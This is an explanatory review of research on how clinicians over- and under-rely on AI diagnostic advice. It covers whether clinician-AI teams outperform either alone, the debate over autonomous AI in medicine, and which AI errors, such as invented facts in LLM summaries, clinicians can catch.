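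In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians who follow bad advice learn from the results. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then found out whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the classification was worthless.

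In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

Because the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, or untreated with untreated.

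The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "barely sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was zero. The average physician treated 11 "barely sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which should have been enough to raise doubts about whether the drug worked.

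Vinas and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to practice. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests. They probably assumed it had. A doctor who believes a classification rests on good research has some reason not to abandon it after 60 patients. In a hospital, though, clinicians may see far fewer than 60 similar patients before they form an opinion of a tool, and often don't learn the outcome.

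### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than novices, but they are still vulnerable to it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence. In this experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

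| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review that describes the experiment as the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Moderate experience made little difference. Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each drop in accuracy may reflect the help that a correct suggestion gives.

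A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared the same people's answers before and after they saw the AI output, so it comes closer to isolating the harm from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points both overall and among students. The students were therefore worse than participants overall at rejecting bad advice, though no worse at accepting good advice.

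Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care doctors did. A researcher on the study suggests this may be because experts can check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

Experience with the particular task seems to matter as well as experience in medicine. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier X-ray experiment in which doctors in internal and emergency medicine were more susceptible to wrong advice than doctors with more expertise in reading the images. The source of the advice did not affect how susceptible physicians were, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general tendency to defer to advice.

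Over-reliance also happens outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. In an older study of a diagnostic system, clinicians abandoned a correct decision for the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*.

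### When the advice is right

Researchers have paid less attention to clinicians who ignore good advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Yet under-reliance may well be the more common problem. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined the results of experiments they had run with more than 300 clinicians in six diagnostic settings. In each, the clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was about 80% accurate, and then gave a final diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to roughly these percentages:

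| Setting | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 14% | 11% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 12% |
| ECGs | 45% | 18% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 40% | 17% |
| Endoscopy: small bowel inflammation | 33% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 31% | 23% |

The middle column is relative AI reliance, and the right-hand column is 100% minus relative self-reliance. In five of the six settings, clinicians who started with a wrong answer rejected right advice more often than they accepted it. The exception, spinal X-rays, involved only seven specialists and 12 images.

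The clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Across the six settings, they were roughly twice as likely to change their answer when the advice was right as when it was wrong. But the 12 radiologists reading knee MRIs changed theirs in only about one in eight disagreements, and did so almost as readily when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

Cabitza and colleagues seem to understate automation bias in these experiments when they call it negligible. A clinician who never changes their mind resists all wrong advice, so some of the resistance here is just a reluctance to switch. In the colitis study, clinicians still gave up nearly a quarter of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

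*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues, 2026) reports 28% appropriate reliance. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who is certain of a correct diagnosis, and stays certain when the AI agrees, lowers the score, so the other 72% of cases weren't necessarily mishandled. The paper describes the result as "well below chance", but 50% isn't the chance level for this measure.

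Other research also points to under-reliance. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI's output only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An algorithm that is better than a physician can improve a decision only by contradicting the physician, but physicians don't know what to do with a prediction that conflicts with their own beliefs.

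Doctors notoriously click past many older computer alerts, such as the pop-up warnings in prescribing software. But an override rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether those decisions were right. If nine in ten warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses 90% of all warnings may be judging every one correctly, while a doctor who dismisses 90% at random will miss about nine in ten of the warnings that matter. Clinicians also follow some bad alerts. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

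Clinicians can also miss good advice by not asking for it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluates SHAKED, a tool built on several LLMs. Doctors in one unit of an emergency department could use it for four weeks while a parallel unit worked without it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift, so after four hours they would be just over a quarter of what they had been.

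Yesil attributes the decline in use to tiredness. That could explain why doctors used the tool less towards the end of a shift, but not why they used it less over the four weeks. They may have lost interest once it was no longer new, or decided that it wasn't worth the time. The second would be reasonable, because patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units and the length of consultations did not differ significantly. The doctors were also selective, with about three times the odds of using SHAKED for radiology consultations. The study shows that they consulted the tool less, but not that they rejected right answers.

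### What decides which error is more common?

How often clinicians misjudge advice depends partly on how accurate they and the tool are. They can under-rely on a tool only when it is right and they would be wrong on their own, and over-rely only when it is wrong and they would be right on their own. In the example of the two doctors, the tool was right in 80 cases and each doctor in 70, which left 20 chances to under-rely and 10 to over-rely. The difference between these two numbers always equals the difference in accuracy. So as tools overtake clinicians, under-reliance should become more common and over-reliance less so, even if clinicians' habits stay the same. Over-reliance could still do more harm overall if the errors it leads to are worse for patients.

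The way researchers measure reliance may also affect what they find. Schemmer and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues asked for a first answer before showing the AI's advice, and both found a lot of under-reliance, perhaps because people are reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to. Vinas and colleagues found strong over-reliance when they showed physicians the AI's label first, which they say is the most common arrangement in practice. If that reluctance explains the difference, experiments that ask for two answers probably exaggerate under-reliance in ordinary clinical work. Giving a first answer doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice, since the students in the radiography study did so and still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong.

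Bjelogrlic and colleagues' summary of the research is that novices tend to over-rely on tools because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may under-rely on them. This fits the knee MRI results, where board-certified radiologists rarely changed their minds. It fits Dratsch and colleagues' results less well, because even very experienced radiologists in that study often accepted wrong suggestions. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will err only by ignoring the tool.

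The effect of workload is harder to interpret. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely. In the SHAKED study, however, doctors consulted the AI less as their shifts went on. Both could be true if busy or tired clinicians do whatever takes the least effort. It is easiest to accept a diagnosis that is already on the screen, to dismiss a warning that disappears at a click, and not to use a chatbot that has to be opened and asked a question. The same tired doctor might therefore over-rely on one tool and neglect another. No study here tested this explanation directly.

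The stakes may matter too. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer was clearly worth the effort of checking. This finding is mildly encouraging for medicine, but the evidence comes largely from lay people doing tasks such as judging the tone of a tweet.

### What planted errors can't show

In an experiment with planted errors, the researchers choose how often the tool is wrong, and this choice largely determines whether the tool seems to help or harm overall. The tool was wrong in three of six cases for one group in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study. In the radiography study, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8. With effects of that size, an AI would improve accuracy overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For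 the students, the figure would be about 42%.

The rates at which people accept right and wrong advice are more informative, but they may change when errors are rare. A participant who catches one obvious mistake may become suspicious of all later advice, while a radiologist whose software has been right for months may have stopped checking it. Experiments with many errors could therefore underestimate over-reliance in practice.

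Planted errors may also differ from the errors that tools make in practice. A researcher can put a mistake into a case that most doctors would diagnose easily, whereas a real tool may fail on the same cases as the clinician. Relative self-reliance excludes cases that both initially get wrong, so clinicians could score 100% on it and still miss cancers that the tool also missed.

Overriding advice for a real patient involves paperwork and possible liability that a written case does not, so clinicians might follow advice in practice that they would have rejected in an experiment. But in practice they can also seek a second opinion, and so catch errors that a participant with 12 minutes and a page of text would miss.

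Hospital records can't easily fill these gaps. They may show whether a doctor accepted or dismissed an alert, but that gives only an agreement rate. Measuring relative AI reliance and self-reliance requires the doctor's unaided opinion and a confirmed diagnosis for each patient. Learning to defer requires the same data, which are hard to get.

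## Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

Much medical software rests on the assumption that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this the "fundamental theorem of informatics". When the pair does do better, researchers call it complementarity. A trial in late 2023 gave an early reason to doubt that doctors and LLMs would achieve it.

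In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual resources, such as Google, and the other half had only the usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%.

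The 92% comes from only 18 answers to six cases. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30. The scoring rewarded thorough written reasoning as well as the right diagnosis, which probably favours an LLM. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of being right compared with those without it, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

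The physicians also never saw the answers that scored 92%. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians typed their own questions. Nine of the 25 physicians with access had used an LLM at most once. Some may have received a worse answer than the researchers did, or never asked for a diagnosis. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions could explain the gap. The trial therefore can't show how many physicians rejected good advice and how many never received it.

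### Why pairing helps in some tasks and hurts in others

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). On average, human-AI pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. Pairing improved on the people's results where people were better than the AI, but worsened the AI's results where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor in which AI agents find and analyse new studies, reports an average shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations.

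This pattern can arise even if people behave the same way in both situations. The clinicians who read ECGs in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments switched to right advice 45% of the time and to wrong advice 18% of the time. Suppose a clinician who switches at those rates judges 100 yes-or-no cases and initially disagrees with the tool in 30. One of the two is right in 80 cases and the other in 70, so the more accurate one is right in 20 of the disagreements.

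| | Tool is better (80 against 70) | Clinician is better (80 against 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's own right answers | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong answers corrected by switching | 9 | 4.5 |
| Right answers lost by switching | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Final right answers | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Better partner alone | 80 | 80 |

This clinician usually keeps their own answer. That works well when they are more accurate than the tool, and an occasional well-chosen switch to the tool's answer improves their results slightly. But when the tool is more accurate, they stay wrong in 11 of the 20 cases in which it would have corrected them. A clinician can avoid these errors only by overriding the tool more selectively as it becomes more accurate.

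Even so, the clinician in the middle column gets seven more cases right with the tool than without it. When studies seem to disagree, it is often because some test whether AI helps the clinician and others test whether the clinician helps the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams. Peng Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the abstract in Fitton's forum post *Nature* (2025). Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, presumably because they made more errors that the tool could correct. The gains were also larger when clinicians saw the AI output along with the case than when they had to form an opinion first.

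The evidence on LLMs is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. Two gave combined scores for diagnosis and management, which were about five points higher with an LLM, but in a new setting Wang and colleagues would expect anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. LLMs saved no time overall. They improved the quality of documentation, although factual error rates were still about 26–36%. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians using the LLM did not consistently outperform it.

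Pairing a clinician with AI can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which staff and AI together screened the records of cancer patients for clinical trials. They were as accurate as people who checked the charts by hand, and much faster.

### Pooling answers by formula

The best evidence that clinicians and AI do better together comes from a study in which no clinician saw the AI's answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) took more than 2,100 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed for the Human Diagnosis Project and had five LLMs diagnose them too. They translated all the answers into a standard medical vocabulary and combined them by formula into the diagnoses of simulated groups. Groups of LLMs outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, and groups of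 both physicians and LLMs did better still, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Even one clinician combined with one LLM was more accurate than either alone, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*.

Pooling works here because physicians and LLMs make different mistakes. When the LLMs failed, a physician often knew the answer. Pooling also benefits from open-ended questions like these, which have hundreds of possible answers. A physician and an LLM that are wrong for different reasons will rarely name the same wrong disease, so when they agree, they are probably right. Agreement means less in a yes-or-no case, where there is only one wrong answer. The Max Planck Institute says the advantage applies particularly to open-ended questions.

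Pooling answers by formula is very different from a clinician deciding whether to override a tool. The formula gives the LLM's answer the same weight however strange it looks. A clinician may have a first opinion to defend and has to work out which of two conflicting answers is wrong, often with no new information. Zöller and colleagues' results therefore show that physicians know things that LLMs miss, but not that physicians will still use that knowledge after reading an LLM's answer. If a physician reads the LLM's answer first and adopts it, pooling the two answers adds no information.

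*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for pooling, in which a formula combines the clinician's unaided answer with the AI's, over showing the clinician the AI's answer as advice. In one of its datasets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy clips, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. This lets researchers compare the diagnoses each endoscopist made with advice to those that pooling would have produced.

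Pooling would be awkward for a hospital to adopt, because the clinician would have to record an answer for every patient before seeing the tool's. A simple vote would also tie whenever the two disagree, as when the endocrinologist in the thyroid case calls the nodule a cyst and the software classifies it as suspicious. Breaking the tie requires an estimate of how reliable each of them is on nodules of this kind, which takes the same scarce data as learning to defer.

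### The 76 emergency patients

The argument that AI should work alone depends on AI being clearly better than physicians. A study published in *Science* in April 2026 is important evidence for this because it used real, untidy hospital records. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses for 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only what was on record at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The difference between o1 and the better physician was about nine patients. With fuller records, the gap narrowed to 82% for o1 against 70–79% for the physicians, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*.

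*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that covered 79 patients, reports that the physicians and o1 received the same text. Two other physicians graded the lists of diagnoses without knowing whether a physician or o1 had written each one, and both usually said they couldn't tell.

But o1 worked from facts that clinicians had collected. The triage record contained a nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. By admission, the record also included doctors' accounts of the patient's history, their examination findings and their reasoning. The two physicians in the comparison worked from the same notes, although in practice they could have seen the patient. So the study shows that o1 interpreted written records better than these two internists did, but not how well it would do if it had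 to produce the record itself. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

Nobody tested physicians working with o1 on these patients. In another of the paper's experiments, on five written cases about how to manage a patient, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41% and physicians without it scored 34%. Wei Xing, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the first two scores suggest doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI. That is possible, but two similar averages are weak evidence for it, since the physicians and GPT-4 could have earned their points on different parts of the cases. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 scored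 92% and physicians with access to it scored far lower, whereas they would have scored close to 92% if they had simply deferred.

Xing's other criticism matters more for deciding when to override the tool. The paper reports how often o1 was wrong but not for which patients. Knowing only that o1 is wrong in a third of triage cases doesn't tell a physician which cases those are. If physicians knew that it did badly with, say, unusual symptoms, they could be more sceptical of it with those patients.

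### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which set off the dispute between doctors and AI advocates. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. Neal is the chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI to treat patients. His father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose models supply much of the article's evidence.

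The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. LLMs already match or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician makes the results worse.
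4. So AI alone is likely to provide better care at these tasks than either physicians or physicians with AI, and by 2030 it will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows.

The authors rely heavily on three comparisons described in Medical Economics for their claim about current performance. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE, a conversational medical AI, favourably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of them. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, and its tests cost 19% less. The physicians in the Microsoft comparison had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors perform with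 their usual help.

The authors cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, Liu and colleagues' review and the 92% and 76% figures from Goh and colleagues' trial as evidence that physicians worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. They blame algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. He is right that overriding a tool becomes harder to justify as it gets more accurate, but o1 was right in 67–82% of the emergency cases, which leaves far more errors for doctors to catch.

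The article makes an exception for radiology, where people and AI currently work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). It makes another for surgery and other physical procedures, which would stay with people.

The paper sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it cites results from GPT-4, which is also out of date. This is fairly reasonable for the claim about AI's own performance, because if an old model beat physicians, its successors probably would too, whereas a draw with an old model is weak evidence about new ones. The same reasoning doesn't work for physicians working with AI. They have had much more practice with LLMs since 2023 and may now ask better questions or defer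 more readily, and a trial with GPT-4 can't show whether they do.

The third step also assumes that there is only one way to combine a clinician with an AI. Nearly all the evidence for it concerns people who see the AI's answer and decide what to do with it. Zöller and colleagues instead combined LLMs' answers with answers that physicians had given independently. The combination did better than the LLMs alone, even though the LLMs were better than most of the physicians. So an AI can outperform physicians and still gain from their answers, if they give them independently. This gain could shrink as LLMs improve and physicians have fewer correct answers to add, but that would have to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the meta-analysis.

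The paper also cites chess, where AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and AI by 2017. But a physician may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, whereas in chess both partners see the whole board.

### The AMA's reply and who gathers the history

The AMA represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the answer. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). This is a weak objection to an article about cognitive tasks, since a patient with chest pain also needs people to examine and treat them. Whyte's better objections are that many of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some don't support the article's thesis, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports. He also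 cites a February 2026 study in which most people failed to get good medical advice from chatbots.

The complaint about blinding is weaker than the one about simulation. Graders in both Goh and colleagues' trial and the *Science* study didn't know whose answers they were marking. But most of the evidence comes from written cases and actors, and Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, and adds that the article is a forecast about the next four years. Faster progress in AI would answer doubts about whether the models are good enough, but trials would still be needed to show what happens to patients.

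In the February study, AI did much worse with laypeople's questions than with cases clinicians had written up. This matters because an AI working alone would have to get the history from the patient. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it is given well-chosen facts. But he argues that patients usually don't know which facts are important, and that physicians find out by asking.

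Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms (their response appears in full in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, 2026). One of them turned "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache", which a patient with that headache would be unlikely to do. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't answer everything Wachter says. A patient with a blood clot in the lung may not mention last week's long flight because they see no connection, so the AI needs to ask. The AMIE results suggest that AI can ask such questions well, although the patients were actors.

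The two authors' best evidence is a study of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The study is closer than the written cases to the decisions clinicians face at work, and it counts against the idea that AI does better only when clinicians have prepared the facts. As in Goh and colleagues' trial, though, physicians may not have read the advice they had access to. Any who didn't read it weren't overriding the AI, so a rule about when to override would not have helped them.

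### What counts as a better decision?

Most of these studies grade a diagnosis or a plan against an answer key or an expert's opinion. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, warns that better scores on such measures don't necessarily mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Peter Brodeur, who co-led the *Science* study, says in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right disease and also suggest unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk.

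This objection also applies to physicians working with AI. Their lower diagnostic scores don't show that they give worse care, just as higher scores don't show that AI alone gives better care. The JAMA paper includes one result from real treatment. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Some of that difference may come from more frequent contact rather than better judgement.

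eMarketer reported Whyte's broader claim that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Wachter similarly stresses the things physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Many of these don't require the power to override an AI. For example, a doctor can break bad news kindly without being free to change the AI's diagnosis.

The framework that the AMA published that month with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for decisions that fit the patient's own goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Suppose the thyroid software puts the chance of cancer at 12%, and the endocrinologist accepts that estimate but doesn't do a biopsy because the patient fears surgery more than a slow-growing tumour. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, a study that scores decisions against the biopsy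 result would count the physician as having worsened the AI's performance.

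## Which errors, biases and missing facts can a clinician catch?

The endocrinologist can find out with one question that a patient dreads surgery, which is a good reason to decline a biopsy. Most reasons for doubting a tool are harder to find. An attentive clinician can catch some failures from signs in the patient or the chart. Others appear only when someone compares the tool's output with outcomes in hundreds of patients, so even a careful clinician may miss them every time.

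### Facts the tool doesn't have

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to follow the protocol and start intravenous fluids. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter. Failing kidneys can't clear a large dose of fluid (Euronews, 2025). Hart objected and a physician stepped in, according to the AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page.

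The flag may have been right. Low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis, and kidney failure doesn't make infection less likely. The catheter meant that fluids could do more harm, so the threshold for giving them was higher. A nurse in Hart's position should hold back the fluids and still pursue the diagnosis. A protocol that ties a treatment to an alert makes it harder to separate those two decisions.

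A test result that hasn't come back yet is another missing fact. Epic, whose record software covers 54% of US patients, supplies a widely used sepsis model that calculates a risk score every few minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the second version's scores from a patient's first hour are unreliable unless a complete blood count is available. At the four US health systems they studied, 10–30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a count. A nurse can see in seconds whether the count is back, but has to know that the early score is unreliable without it.

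Clinicians also need to know which facts a tool already uses. If a risk score includes age, a doctor who discounts the score because the patient is young has counted age twice.

### Errors already in the record

A man in London who didn't have diabetes received an invitation to a diabetes screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake to a summary in the man's medical record, generated by an AI tool called Annie. The summary listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and gave the address of a hospital that doesn't exist. The man had actually been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. He took the letter for an administrative error. The next day, a nurse doing a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through his record with him, according to Patient Safety Learning.

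A risk score that used "diabetes" from this record would have been calculated correctly from a false input. The nurse could catch the error because people generally know whether they have diabetes, but they can't usually correct a potassium level or notice that a scan belongs to someone else. *Diabetic eye screening*, a UK government page about past incidents, describes a case in which staff saved one person's images under another's details and both received wrong results. No AI was involved, but an AI tool would have graded those images without any sign of trouble. The clinician's best protection is to check the name and date on the image and to be suspicious when a finding doesn't fit the patient.

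Clinicians can catch many errors in the record one patient at a time, but they can still miss a wrong entry that looks ordinary. Machines at some English laboratories gave biased results for HbA1c, the blood test doctors use to diagnose diabetes, and the health service has had to invite people back for new tests. A result that is slightly too high looks much like a correct one.

A large language model may miss these errors too. Large language models gave detailed responses to made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases, according to research cited in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*.

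### Invented and omitted facts in LLM answers

The AI invented the false diabetes diagnosis, which then became an error in the record. Once someone files a summary like this, later readers and tools will treat it as part of the patient's history.

In a study described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical notes that LLMs wrote under 18 experimental set-ups. The LLMs invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omitted it at a rate of 3.45%. The researchers classed 44% of the inventions as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, ten notes of 40 sentences each would contain about six invented statements, including two or three that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

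A clinician can check an invented statement against its source, but may see no reason to. In a study of simulated primary care records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control, which is a common reason. The full record showed that the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The reviewer found the mistake only by going back to the record.

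Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. The clinician must already know the missing fact or reread the whole record. Omissions also seem to be more common. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, found clinically incomplete answers in 19 of them and fabricated or contradictory content in ten. The consequences are often minor. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

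Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested two small LLMs on a standard laptop at a German hospital. Specialists from several fields discussed 17 cancer patients, agreed on a recommendation for each, and only then saw what the LLMs had proposed. The LLMs sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy that the documents mentioned, and one mistook a biopsy for an operation that had left some tumour behind. The specialists noticed these errors, but they had just gone through each case in detail, which a doctor with a full clinic may not have done. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The specialists also changed one recommendation after an LLM pointed out an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up.

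An LLM can also have the right facts and reach the wrong conclusion. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

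Of those 33 errors, 28 concerned a man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A clinician who read the explanation could catch this. Fast breathing during an asthma attack normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring. Someone who read only the recommendation would have no warning, nor would most patients, for whom OpenAI designed the product.

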